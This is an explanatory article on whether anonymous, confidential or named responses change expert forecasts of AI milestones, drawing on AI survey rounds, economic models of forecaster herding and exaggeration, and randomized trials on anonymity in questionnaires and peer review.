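# Anonymous and Named Responses in Expert Surveys on AI Milestones

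## What it means to answer an expert survey anonymously

Expert surveys are one of the main sources of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). An organiser asks people who work in the field when machines will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely that is by a given date. The organiser then publishes totals, averages and medians, usually without names. Company heads, professors and commentators also give dates under their own names in interviews and essays.

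Anonymous and named forecasts often disagree. The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers as a group gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same chance by 2034. The eight-year gap may have nothing to do with his signing his forecast. His forecast is one person's view, while the survey combines the answers of many researchers. He also defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, an easier target than the survey's. To learn how being named affects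 a forecast, one would first have to account for such differences.

### What a milestone forecast states

A forecast of when a milestone will be reached is meaningful only if the milestone is defined. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. They told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A researcher who expects such machines in 2040 but thinks law and habit will keep them out of most workplaces until 2070 should therefore answer 2040.

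The term is older than this definition. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it in a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They required only that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar. The two definitions are easy to confuse. In one passage of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the older wording as if ESPAI had used it. They also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since one is forecasting a capability and the other its economic consequences.

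Respondents can give the time in several forms, the simplest being a single year or a range of years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 24.3% expected AGI within the next two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Another 22.3% thought it already exists. Such answers are quick to give but don't show how sure the respondent is.

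ESPAI respondents give probabilistic forecasts instead. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of their respondents three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach each one. They gave the other half three fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within each.

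For a perfectly consistent person the form makes no difference. Suppose that a respondent's probability of HLMI within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/10) × e^(−*t*/10)

which is a gamma distribution, a curve that rises from zero and flattens out towards certainty. With fixed probabilities, this respondent would answer about 5, 17 and 39 years. With fixed periods the answers would be about 26%, 59% and 91%. Both sets of numbers describe one belief. A request for a single year is harder to satisfy, because the most likely moment is 10 years away, the point of even odds about 17 and the average 20. Two people who hold this same belief could name years a decade apart. (Real respondents are less tidy than the curve, and their answers do shift with the form of the question.)

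Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their headline result for 2023 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Any given respondent may not have given that year, and it is not the median of the individual dates. If a newspaper compares it with one executive's "within five years", it is comparing a point on an averaged curve with a remark whose intended probability is unknown.

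### Who can link the answer to the person

In everyday speech, an anonymous survey is any survey that prints no names. Universities use the word more narrowly when they advise researchers. North Dakota State University (NDSU), in *What is the difference between anonymous and confidential?* (2024), calls data anonymous only if nobody, including the researcher, can trace them to a person. If the researcher can trace them but promises to keep the link private, the data are confidential. The loose use persists partly because people use "anonymisation" for many ways of removing identifying details, as Abrahamse notes in an answer for the University of Cape Town's library.

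By this standard, ESPAI is a confidential survey. In 2023 the organisers emailed each researcher a private link, offered $50 or an equivalent reward, and said the results would be anonymized. They later looked up public information on a random sample of 369 respondents, including their gender, region, citations and whether they worked in industry, and compared it with their answers about HLMI. To make this comparison, somebody had to know, at least during the analysis, which answers belonged to whom.

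Keeping the link between names and answers lets organisers pay participants, check that the person answering is the expert they invited, and count each expert once. Without it, the Forecasting Research Institute could not run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same experts answer repeated surveys. An open web form with no identifiers would be closer to true anonymity, but non-experts could fill it in, and more than once.

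Pseudonymous responses carry an invented name or a code that stays the same from one answer to the next, so readers can follow a forecaster's record for years without learning who it is. NDSU counts data that a code links to an individual as identifiable. An organiser who holds the key to the code can therefore identify who gave a pseudonymous answer, just as with a confidential one. If a forecaster picks a username and gives no other details, even the organiser may not be able to identify them, though one careless mention of the username elsewhere can reveal who gave every past answer.

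A named response is an answer that the organiser publishes with the respondent's name. An organiser can publish a list of participants without publishing named responses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had 272 experts rate risks anonymously and then read one another's reasoning. The article mentions that two staff of Commonwealth Bank of Australia were on the panel. Their colleagues may well know who the two are without knowing how either rated the risks.

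However, a list of participants can reveal how each of them probably answered. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Someone who knew only that a colleague was among the 25 could attribute that view to her with an 80% chance of being right. If all 25 had agreed, the list of participants would have revealed every participant's view on this point.

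The table sets out who can normally connect a person with an answer.

| Type of response | Organiser | Fellow respondents | Employer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | No | No | No | No |
| Confidential | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confidential, with a published list of participants | Yes | Know who took part | Knows who took part | Knows who took part |
| Pseudonymous | Usually | See the pseudonym | Sees the pseudonym | Sees the pseudonym |
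| Named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The employer has its own column because its interest in the answer may differ from everyone else's. A researcher at an AI company might be comfortable with other panel members knowing her forecast but very uncomfortable with her manager knowing it. The promise "we will not publish your name" protects her from both audiences only if the published details do not identify her.

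Background details can sometimes identify a respondent who gives no name. The University of Maine's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* excludes from anonymous data any combination of details that would probably identify someone, such as occupation and years in the job within a small sample. Clark University's *anonymous vs confidential* gives the example of 400 students of whom exactly one is a Christian, female, first-year philosophy major. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* describes a hypothetical professor who believes that she has answered anonymously, although her age band, ethnicity and department point to her alone. AI research has many groups small enough for this to happen. When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*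 attributed the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80%, to three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg, whom a colleague could probably identify without their names.

One publication can also mix anonymous and named responses. Cybernews supplemented the group results of its poll with an interview, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports both the percentages and the opinion of John Licato, an associate professor at the University of South Florida. Only Licato's remarks are a named response, so a reader who remembers the article as "what AI researchers think" has merged them with the anonymous percentages.

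### Different people or different answers

Named forecasts can differ from unnamed ones for two basic reasons. Different people may have answered, which is a selection effect, or the same people may give one forecast when named and another when unnamed, which is a reporting effect.

If ten experts expect a milestone in 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 80 years, and all of them answer a confidential survey frankly, the median is 22.5 years. If only the four with the shortest expectations speak in public, the median their audience hears is 9 years. The milestone then seems 13.5 years closer, even though nobody has misreported anything.

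Suppose instead that all ten speak publicly and each takes 3 years off their answer. The public median is then 19.5 years, and the 3-year gap comes entirely from what people say rather than who speaks. If only the four speak and each also takes 3 years off, the public median falls to 6 years. Of the resulting 16.5-year gap, 13.5 years come from selection and 3 from reporting.

Someone who sees only the medians cannot make this division. If the expert who expects 80 years does not respond and the other nine answer truthfully, the median is 20, almost the same as the 19.5 that resulted when all ten shortened their answers. A reporting effect can also leave the median unchanged. If the five experts with the shortest expectations each subtract 3 years and the other five each add 3, the median is still 22.5, even though all ten gave answers they do not believe.

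Selection effects can be very large even when respondents answer honestly and anonymously. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, a question adapted from ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The paper does not attribute the whole gap to selection, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered bands where ESPAI accepted any number, and asked more than two years later.

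Nonresponse biases a survey's results only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, highly cited researchers (those with 1,000 citations or more) responded at only 69% of the base rate. Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between citations and HLMI forecasts, though the subsample was fairly small, so they could have missed a modest one. People who took their first degree in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, at 84% of the base rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their lower response rate will have made the overall forecast a little later than it should be.

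The same reasoning applies to employers. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth scenarios than researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that ESPAI's organisers think these companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because they publish less and less in the venues the survey used to find people to invite. If journalists mostly quote people from the laboratories while the survey mostly reaches academics, the quotes and the survey results will differ even if everyone would say the same thing in private and in print.

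### How to separate the two effects

One way to measure the effect of anonymity is to ask the same experts twice, once in confidence and once for publication. Comparing each expert's two answers removes selection effects, provided that everyone answers both times. It would also reveal individual changes that leave the median the same, such as five experts subtracting 3 years and five adding 3. However, an expert who wrote "20 years" on a confidential form in March may remember it and repeat it in public in April to be consistent, which makes the reporting effect look smaller than it is. A striking new AI system could also appear between the two dates and change everyone's mind. Asking half of the experts in the reverse order helps with both problems, though some may still repeat their earlier answer.

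An organiser could instead choose at random which respondents will be named in print. The two groups will on average hold the same expectations, so any gap between their answers beyond what chance would produce is a reporting effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question, so that those who answer each version are an unbiased sample of the whole. The survey did not randomise whether respondents were named.

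Ten experts would be far too few for such an experiment. Random assignment might put those who expect 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 years in one group and those who expect 8, 15, 25, 40 and 80 in the other. The medians would then be 20 and 25 years, and this 5-year gap, present even if everyone answered candidly, would obscure a reporting effect of 3 years.

Refusals are a harder problem because they reintroduce selection after the draw. Suppose that the sample is large, with the same spread of views as the ten, and that everyone who expects the milestone in 40 years or more declines on learning that they will be named. The median in the named group falls to 15 years while the confidential group stays at 22.5, so naming appears to make people shorten their forecasts. To prevent this, the organiser can ask everyone to agree to accept either treatment before the draw. The result then applies to experts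 who are willing to be named, and provides little evidence about those who would answer only in confidence.

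## Why being named could change a forecast

Economists have built several models of why a forecaster might publish a figure she does not believe. The models concern professionals who forecast growth, interest rates or company earnings under their own names, with employers and clients watching. In some models the forecaster moves towards what others expect, which is called herding, while in others she moves away from it, which is called strategic exaggeration. Each model's distortion arises under stated conditions, so we can ask whether those conditions also hold for AI researchers.

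### The honest forecast

To call a forecast distorted, one needs to know what an honest forecast would have been. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, start from a public expectation that everyone shares. It is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and precision ν, where precision is one divided by the variance, so that higher precision means less uncertainty. Each forecaster also has a private signal *s*, which equals the truth plus a random error of precision τ. The errors of different forecasters are independent. The honest forecast is the best estimate from both pieces of information:

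(νμ + τ*s*) / (ν + τ)

An AI researcher's private signal might be an unpublished result. It might also be her own interpretation of public evidence. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) suggest in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Economic Forecasting*, that private signals can stand for the different models people use to interpret public information.

Suppose that the public expects a milestone in 20 years, that it will in fact arrive in 12, and that researchers' private signals vary but average 12. If ν = τ, an honest researcher gives equal weight to the public expectation and to her signal. A researcher whose signal is 12 will therefore say 16, and 16 is also the average of all the honest forecasts. If everyone put 70% of the weight on the signal, the average would be 14.4 years. With 30% it would be 17.6. (The 70% and 30% are only illustrations.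 The normal distribution is also a simplification, since it gives some probability to dates that have already passed.)

The average forecast is four years too late, even though everyone reported honestly. Forecasts that are closer to the public expectation than the outcome is are therefore not in themselves a sign of herding, although Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often treats them as one.

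### Reputation as a reason to agree

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore substantial private information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers receive informative signals about whether the investment will pay, while dumb ones receive noise. Employers see both decisions and the outcome, then revise their opinions of each manager. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same errors. Two managers who disagree therefore look less likely to be smart, and the second can avoid this by copying the first.

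Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, argue that this assumption about shared errors is unnecessary except in a special case. Suppose the public gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a researcher's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Anna's evidence points to an early date and she says "within 20 years", which raises the probability to 78%. Ben's evidence points to a late date, which brings the probability back down to 60%. He still thinks "within 20 years" will probably turn out to be right, and he will look smarter if people believe his evidence pointed that way. He therefore agrees with Anna whichever way his evidence points, so his forecast adds no information to hers. Shared errors are needed to explain his agreement only if the starting probability is exactly 50%, because he would otherwise be indifferent.

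Ben might agree with Anna even if he isn't thinking about his reputation, because her statement is evidence about the milestone. Economists call this statistical herding, and in simple cases like this one it leads to the same answer as reputational herding. A promise of confidentiality can remove only reputational herding, because a respondent who has read Anna's forecast will still give it weight when nobody can see his name.

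The model also assumes that people speak one after another, as they usually do when they forecast AI publicly. It predicts that their forecasts will cluster around the early ones. In a confidential survey, respondents usually answer without seeing one another's answers. If the survey shows more disagreement than public statements do, the reason could be that respondents weren't publicly named, that they didn't see earlier answers, or both.

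Conformity can benefit a forecaster even when she speaks alone. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model of "reputational cheap talk", a forecaster wants her audience to think she is well informed, but neither she nor the audience knows how accurate her signals generally are. Once the outcome is known, the audience infers her signal from her forecast and compares that signal with the outcome.

A researcher with a signal of 12 years would honestly forecast 16. An audience that trusted her would work back to 12. She herself expects the milestone in 16 years, however, so she expects her signal to look four years out. She would rather have the audience believe that her signal was 16. An honest forecaster with that signal would say 18, and so she says 18. This amounts to a weight of only 25% on her signal. In general the weight is the square of the honest one:

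(τ / (τ + ν))²

If every researcher did the same, the average forecast would move from 16 years to 18.

A fully rational audience would expect this shading and correct for it, which would give the researcher a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no forecast can then reveal her private signal exactly. In the simplest stable outcome, she conveys only whether her signal lies above or below the public expectation. If the public expectation and the private signals both have a standard deviation of 8 years, the audience would interpret the two possible messages as about 15.5 and 24.5 years. These forecasts are vague but not shaded. Shading towards the public expectation persists if the audience is less than fully rational, and it can also persist if the researcher cares about accuracy as well as reputation. Most readers of a news interview about AI probably do not work out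 how much the researcher has shaded her answer, so shading seems the more relevant case here.

Two changes to the model weaken or reverse this result. If the audience commits in advance to scoring each forecast by its distance from the outcome, the forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. If the forecaster knows her own ability, she has a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people have reason to depart further from the public expectation, so a bold forecast suggests talent.

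When a forecast concerns a distant milestone, its audience may never be able to compare it with the outcome during the forecaster's career. Marinovic and colleagues write that forecasters who cared only about reputation, and whose audience never observed the outcome, would simply repeat the public expectation. They also describe an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole in which the audience again judges managers without seeing the outcome, but the managers know the quality of their own information and exaggerate. For a forecast of high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s, the theory could therefore predict strong conformity or deliberate boldness, depending on how much researchers know about their own forecasting skill. Few researchers can have learned much about this skill from forecasts of this kind.

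### Prizes and publicity as reasons to differ

Some audiences reward only the best forecast. The *Wall Street Journal*, for instance, has run a regular survey of economists and usually writes about the most accurate forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a winner-take-all contest in which a very large number of forecasters submit forecasts at the same time. Those closest to the outcome share the prize, so each forecaster wants to be right when few others are.

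The researcher from the earlier example, who honestly expects 16 years, would gain by saying 15 if all her rivals were honest and the standard deviation were 8 years for both the public expectation and the signals. Her chance of being exactly right falls by about 1.6%, but the number of rivals who would share the prize with her falls by about 6.8%, because honest forecasts cluster around the public expectation of 20. With these numbers, she would do best to ignore the public expectation and say 12.

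If everyone exaggerates, forecasts far from 20 become more crowded and there is less to gain from moving outwards. The contest settles at a point where each forecaster puts this weight on her signal:

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

When ν = τ, the weight is about 62%, compared with 50% for an honest forecast, and the average forecast in the example is 15.1 years. Someone who knew this weight could recover every signal and undo the exaggeration. A newspaper reader would not know it and would take the 15.1 years at face value.

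Forecasters may give different forecasts even if they have no private information. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that forecasters talk to one another and agree completely about the probability of each outcome. The forecasters sell to two kinds of customer: intensive users, who follow a forecaster's record closely, and occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time. In an earlier version, Laster and colleagues express this through the forecaster's wage, which falls with the square of her error and rises with the publicity she wins for her employer by being exactly right. She shares that publicity with everyone else who is exactly right.

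Suppose that 100 forecasters agree that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 20 years, a 20% chance each for 15 and 25 years, and a 10% chance each for 10 and 30. If they cared only about accuracy, they would all forecast the mean, 20 years. But if they cared only about the publicity for being right, their forecasts would be spread in proportion to the probabilities, with 40 of them saying 20 years, 20 each saying 15 and 25, and 10 each saying 10 and 30. Nobody would gain by switching, because a forecaster who moved from 10 years to 20 would be four times as likely to win but would share the publicity with four times as many people. An outsider would think the forecasters disagreed by up to 20 years, even though their beliefs are identical.

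When accuracy and publicity both count, the number of forecasters who choose a figure *x* years from the mean is

*P f*(*x*) / (*k* + *r x*²)

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability everyone agrees on, *P* is the value of the publicity, *r* is the importance of accuracy relative to publicity, and *k* adjusts the total to the number of forecasters. A higher *r* makes forecasts less extreme. If employers differ, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity take the most unusual positions. By this reasoning, a commentator whose income depends on attention should give more extreme dates than a company's internal adviser, even if they agree about AI.

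Laster and colleagues show that the average forecast stays unbiased if the distribution is symmetric. Dates for AI milestones are rarely distributed symmetrically, since a milestone cannot arrive before today but may take a century. In the formula above, the accuracy term discourages forecasts in the long late tail more than those on the short early side, so the average will usually be somewhat too early.

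A named forecaster may well care about her reputation and also want to win. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model and find that forecasts are honest only at one exact balance between them. Forecasters herd if they care more about reputation than that, and exaggerate if they care more about winning. When the model was fitted to forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004, forecasters appeared to put about 27% of the weight on their private signals, whereas honest forecasting would have put 13% there. Marinovic and colleagues add that overconfidence could produce the same pattern, because people who overrate their own evidence exaggerate without any strategic motive.

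### How exaggeration can improve the average

An exaggerated forecast is on average less accurate than an honest one, because the honest forecast gives each piece of information its proper weight. But the average of many exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than the average of many honest ones. The table shows this for the example, where the true date is 12 years and the public expectation and the signals each have a standard deviation of 8 years. The typical individual error is the root mean squared error.

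| Weight on own signal | Average forecast (years) | Typical individual error (years) | Error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (reputational shading) | 18.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 17.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% (honest) | 16.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 62% (contest) | 15.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 14.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 |

The errors in private signals differ from person to person and cancel in a large group. The public expectation is the same for everyone, so its error of eight years does not cancel. Each honest forecaster is right to give it half the weight, because she has only one private signal to combine with it. Someone who could see the signals of 100 researchers should give it a weight of only 1 in 101 and forecast about 12.1 years. As Marinovic and colleagues point out, a simple average of honest forecasts therefore always gives too much weight to the public expectation. Exaggeration reduces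 this excess weight, and herding increases it.

Economic data show some sign of this combination. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individual forecasters revise their figures too much while the average forecast moves too little, and mentions strategic behaviour as one possible explanation.

The benefit disappears if the researchers' signals share an error. Suppose a misleading test result has persuaded most of them that progress is faster than it is, so their signals average 4 years when the truth is still 12. Honest forecasts would average 12, which is correct, but a 70% weight on the signals would lower the average to 8.8. Such shared errors are likely because AI researchers read many of the same papers and use many of the same systems. Herding also makes people's errors more alike. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* gives herding among stock analysts who publish one after another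 as one reason why their consensus is a poor guide to company earnings.

### Why anonymity may not restore honesty

If naming causes the distortion, leaving the names out would presumably remove it. The Handbook chapter examines this idea using the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Economists call the survey anonymous, but its answers are pseudonymous because they carry code numbers.

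Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who wrote in 1993 that withholding names lets participants take an extreme position they believe in "without feeling pressure to conform to the consensus forecast". The organisers generally keep people on the panel if their long-term accuracy is satisfactory, so one bad year does little harm. If these conditions make the answers honest, a researcher can use them as a benchmark and treat any difference in the same people's named forecasts as a reporting effect.

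The chapter then gives reasons to doubt that anonymous answers are honest. Its models predict what people do when they have something to gain, but an anonymous forecaster gets neither credit nor blame, and so has little reason to give any particular answer. According to people in the industry, forecasters often seem to submit the figures they have already prepared for publication. A second figure would take effort and bring no reward, and the survey's editor could compare it with the published one and discover that the forecaster had been shading her public answer.

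The chapter's limited data do not settle the matter. It reports that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were even more dispersed than those in a survey that prints names, and suggests that anonymous forecasters may exaggerate more. The same result could arise because people stopped herding once their names were hidden, because they answered carelessly, or because the two surveys had different participants. The chapter calls for more careful work and proposes matching the two sets of forecasts person by person. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) cite Tom Stark's analysis of the Philadelphia survey as confirming that its participants face incentives similar to those of named forecasters.

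In AI surveys, probably only some respondents recycle old forecasts. A company head or well-known commentator has publicly predicted a date and may repeat it on a confidential form. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered ESPAI have probably never published a forecast. Their answers are less likely to contain posturing, but some may be the first number that came to mind.

### Motives the models leave out

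The basic models assume that forecasters do not care what people do with their forecasts. Loyalty to an employer breaks this assumption. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's own company. They looked for a similar lean in forecasts of US growth and did not find one, possibly because strong growth does not divide employers into winners and losers as clearly as exchange-rate changes do.

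Marinovic and colleagues extend their model to forecasters who are rewarded for leaning in one direction. In the extended model, the reward shifts every forecast by the same amount, so averaging over a larger panel does not remove the error. An AI company that is raising money may prefer early dates, while one that wants to avoid regulation may prefer late ones, so the direction of the error depends on the employer and may change with circumstances.

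Advocacy can affect named forecasts in a similar way. A researcher who wants governments to prepare for dangerous AI may give a date at the early end of the range she finds plausible, and one who thinks such fears distract from present harms may give a date at the late end. If both kinds of advocate speak in public, their forecasts will spread apart, though the average may hardly move. A forecast might also affect when the milestone is reached, for example by attracting investment or prompting new rules. The basic model assumes that this doesn't happen.

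A named researcher may also fear looking alarmist or naive. This resembles the concern for reputation in the models, but the penalty comes as soon as she gives her forecast, whether or not it proves correct. Fear of seeming alarmist should push dates later and estimates of risk lower. Fear of seeming naive could push either way, since one audience may think it naive to expect AGI within three years and another to expect it only after fifty. She then moves her forecast towards what her audience finds sensible, so she might give different dates to a university seminar and a meeting of investors.

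Being named can also make people more careful. Croushore reports that some economists worry about anonymous forecasts because forecasters who aren't accountable face fewer consequences for a poor forecast. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock argued in a 1999 review that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves but don't know what their audience thinks. Many public statements about AI don't meet the second condition, because the speaker knows what the audience believes.

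In the model, extra care makes a researcher's signal more precise. If care doubled the precision of everyone's signals in the example, honest researchers would put two-thirds of the weight on them and the average forecast would be 14.7 years. Researchers who took no extra care but exaggerated by using the same weight would also average 14.7 years. Individual forecasts would typically be off by 4.6 years in the careful group and 6.0 years among the exaggerators. An organiser who sees only that naming moved the average to an earlier date cannot tell which has happened until the milestone arrives.

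The table compares people's named forecasts with their honest ones. It assumes, as in the example, that private evidence points to an earlier date than the public expects. If the evidence points to a later date, the entries for shading, contests, known talent and care reverse.

| Motive | Mean date of named forecasts | Spread of named forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier speakers to protect a reputation | Towards the dates given first | Falls |
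| Shading to look well informed, before a trusting audience | Later, towards the public expectation | Falls |
| The same motive, before an audience that expects shading | No systematic shift | Few distinct answers; spread may rise or fall |
| Showing talent that the forecaster knows she has | Earlier, away from the public expectation | Rises |
| Winning a contest | Earlier, away from the public expectation | Rises |
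| Publicity, when everyone has the same information | No shift if the distribution is symmetric | Rises |
| Loyalty to an employer | Towards the date that suits the employer | Unchanged if employers' interests agree; tends to rise if they differ |
| Advocacy | Towards the date that helps the cause | Rises if there are advocates on both sides |
| Fear of seeming alarmist | Later | Falls, as the earliest dates move back |
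| Fear of seeming naive | Towards what the audience finds sensible | Falls if the audience is the same for all |
| Care induced by accountability | Earlier, towards the truth | May rise or fall |

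## Randomised trials of naming respondents

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to forecast either under their own names or anonymously. The nearest experiment with AI researchers concerned peer review at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) describes how the experimenters randomly varied whether reviewers could see one another's names while discussing submissions online. They tested whether hiding the names changed how much reviewers took part, how polite they were and how strongly senior reviewers influenced the decision. The reviewers made no forecasts, and the organisers still knew the hidden names, as they do in a Delphi panel.

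The rest of the evidence comes from trials in which other people answered other questions. The trials also differ in who could link a person to an answer, so we cannot simply pool their results.

### Admitting something embarrassing

In a small experiment, students who had cheated admitted it far more often when promised anonymity. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and promised some of them anonymity and others only confidentiality. For 79 of the students, they had independent evidence of whether the student had cheated. Among those who had, 74% of the students promised anonymity admitted it, compared with 25% of those promised confidentiality. Whether students read that a behaviour was common or rare had no effect.

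Ong and Weiss knew who had cheated, so the gap measures a difference in honesty. Suppose 40 of every 100 students have cheated and nobody confesses falsely. A confidential survey would then put the rate at 10% and an anonymous one at about 30%, so even the anonymous survey would miss about a quarter of the cheaters. The 49-point gap is based on 79 students at most, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

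ESPAI and most other AI surveys are confidential, the same condition under which only a quarter of the students who had cheated admitted it. If AI researchers were as guarded about their forecasts as students are about cheating, organisers would have to make sure that even they could not link answers to people, as well as leaving names out of the published results.

More privacy does not always bring more disclosure, however. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted a questionnaire to 324 American men who had served in the armed forces around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It asked about sexual abuse, combat, mental health and other private matters. Murdoch and colleagues divided the men at random among three levels of privacy:

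- The questionnaire carried a visible code that identified the man.
- Only the return envelope carried a code, and staff separated it from the questionnaire on arrival.
- The questionnaire and envelope carried no identifying code, and the man sent back a coded postcard separately, so nobody could link him to his answers.

The researchers expected disclosure to rise with each increase in privacy. Instead, 15% of respondents reported sexual abuse when the code was on the questionnaire, 33% when it was on the envelope and 14% when they were fully anonymous. Reports of childhood physical abuse were highest under full anonymity (76%, against 57% and 59% in the other two groups), while signs of PTSD were most common in the least private group. Only the difference in sexual abuse was statistically significant, meaning it was too large to be easily explained by chance.

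Part of the explanation may be that different kinds of men responded at each level of privacy. Response rates were similar, at 56%, 63% and 62%. But in the envelope group, 65% of those who responded had used the veterans' mental health services in the past year, compared with 35% of those who did not respond. In the postcard group, the figures were 33% and 45%.

Researchers cannot normally make this comparison in an anonymous survey, because they don't know who didn't reply. Murdoch and colleagues managed it by printing a short code on the back of each questionnaire, disguised as part of the return address. The code gave a few facts about the veteran, such as his age band and branch of service, and thousands of others could have had the same code.

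Murdoch and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference in reported abuse came from honesty and how much from who replied. They had designed the trial mainly to test payments, which affected participation more than privacy did. Of the men who received $20, 68% replied, compared with 53% of those who received $10. Each privacy group contained fewer than 70 respondents, and the trial compared so many outcomes that one or two differences could have arisen by chance. Still, removing names from an AI survey could create the same uncertainty about whether answers differed because experts were more honest or because different experts replied.

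### Signing a professional judgement

A journal peer reviewer's position is closer to that of an AI researcher making a forecast. She gives an expert opinion on a question that may have no agreed right answer, and a colleague may resent it. Many journals tell reviewers who wrote the paper but don't tell authors who reviewed it. Three medical trials varied how widely the reviewer's name would be known.

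Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, selected two reviewers for each of 125 papers submitted to the British medical journal BMJ. They asked one of the two, chosen at random, to be named to the paper's author. Walsh and colleagues ran a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, with 408 reviews by people who had agreed beforehand to be named. By the time of the third trial, BMJ reviewers were already signing their reviews to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*, therefore randomly chose about half of 471 papers and told their reviewers that the signed reviews might appear on the journal's website.

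In the table, the figure for the more exposed reviewers comes first. A favourable recommendation is anything short of rejection.

| Trial | Who would learn the name | Quality of review (1 to 5) | Favourable recommendation | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | The author, or nobody outside the journal | 3.09 v 3.06 | 56% v 47% | Similar |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry* | The author, or nobody outside the journal | 3.35 v 3.14 | 82% v 67% | 123 v 99 minutes |
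| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 | Any reader, or the author only | 3.40 v 3.36 | 61.6% v 57.4% | 182 v 157 minutes |

Naming had little effect on quality. All three teams had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor. The psychiatry result was statistically significant but only half that size. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open scientific practices, describes the effects on quality as generally neutral to positive.

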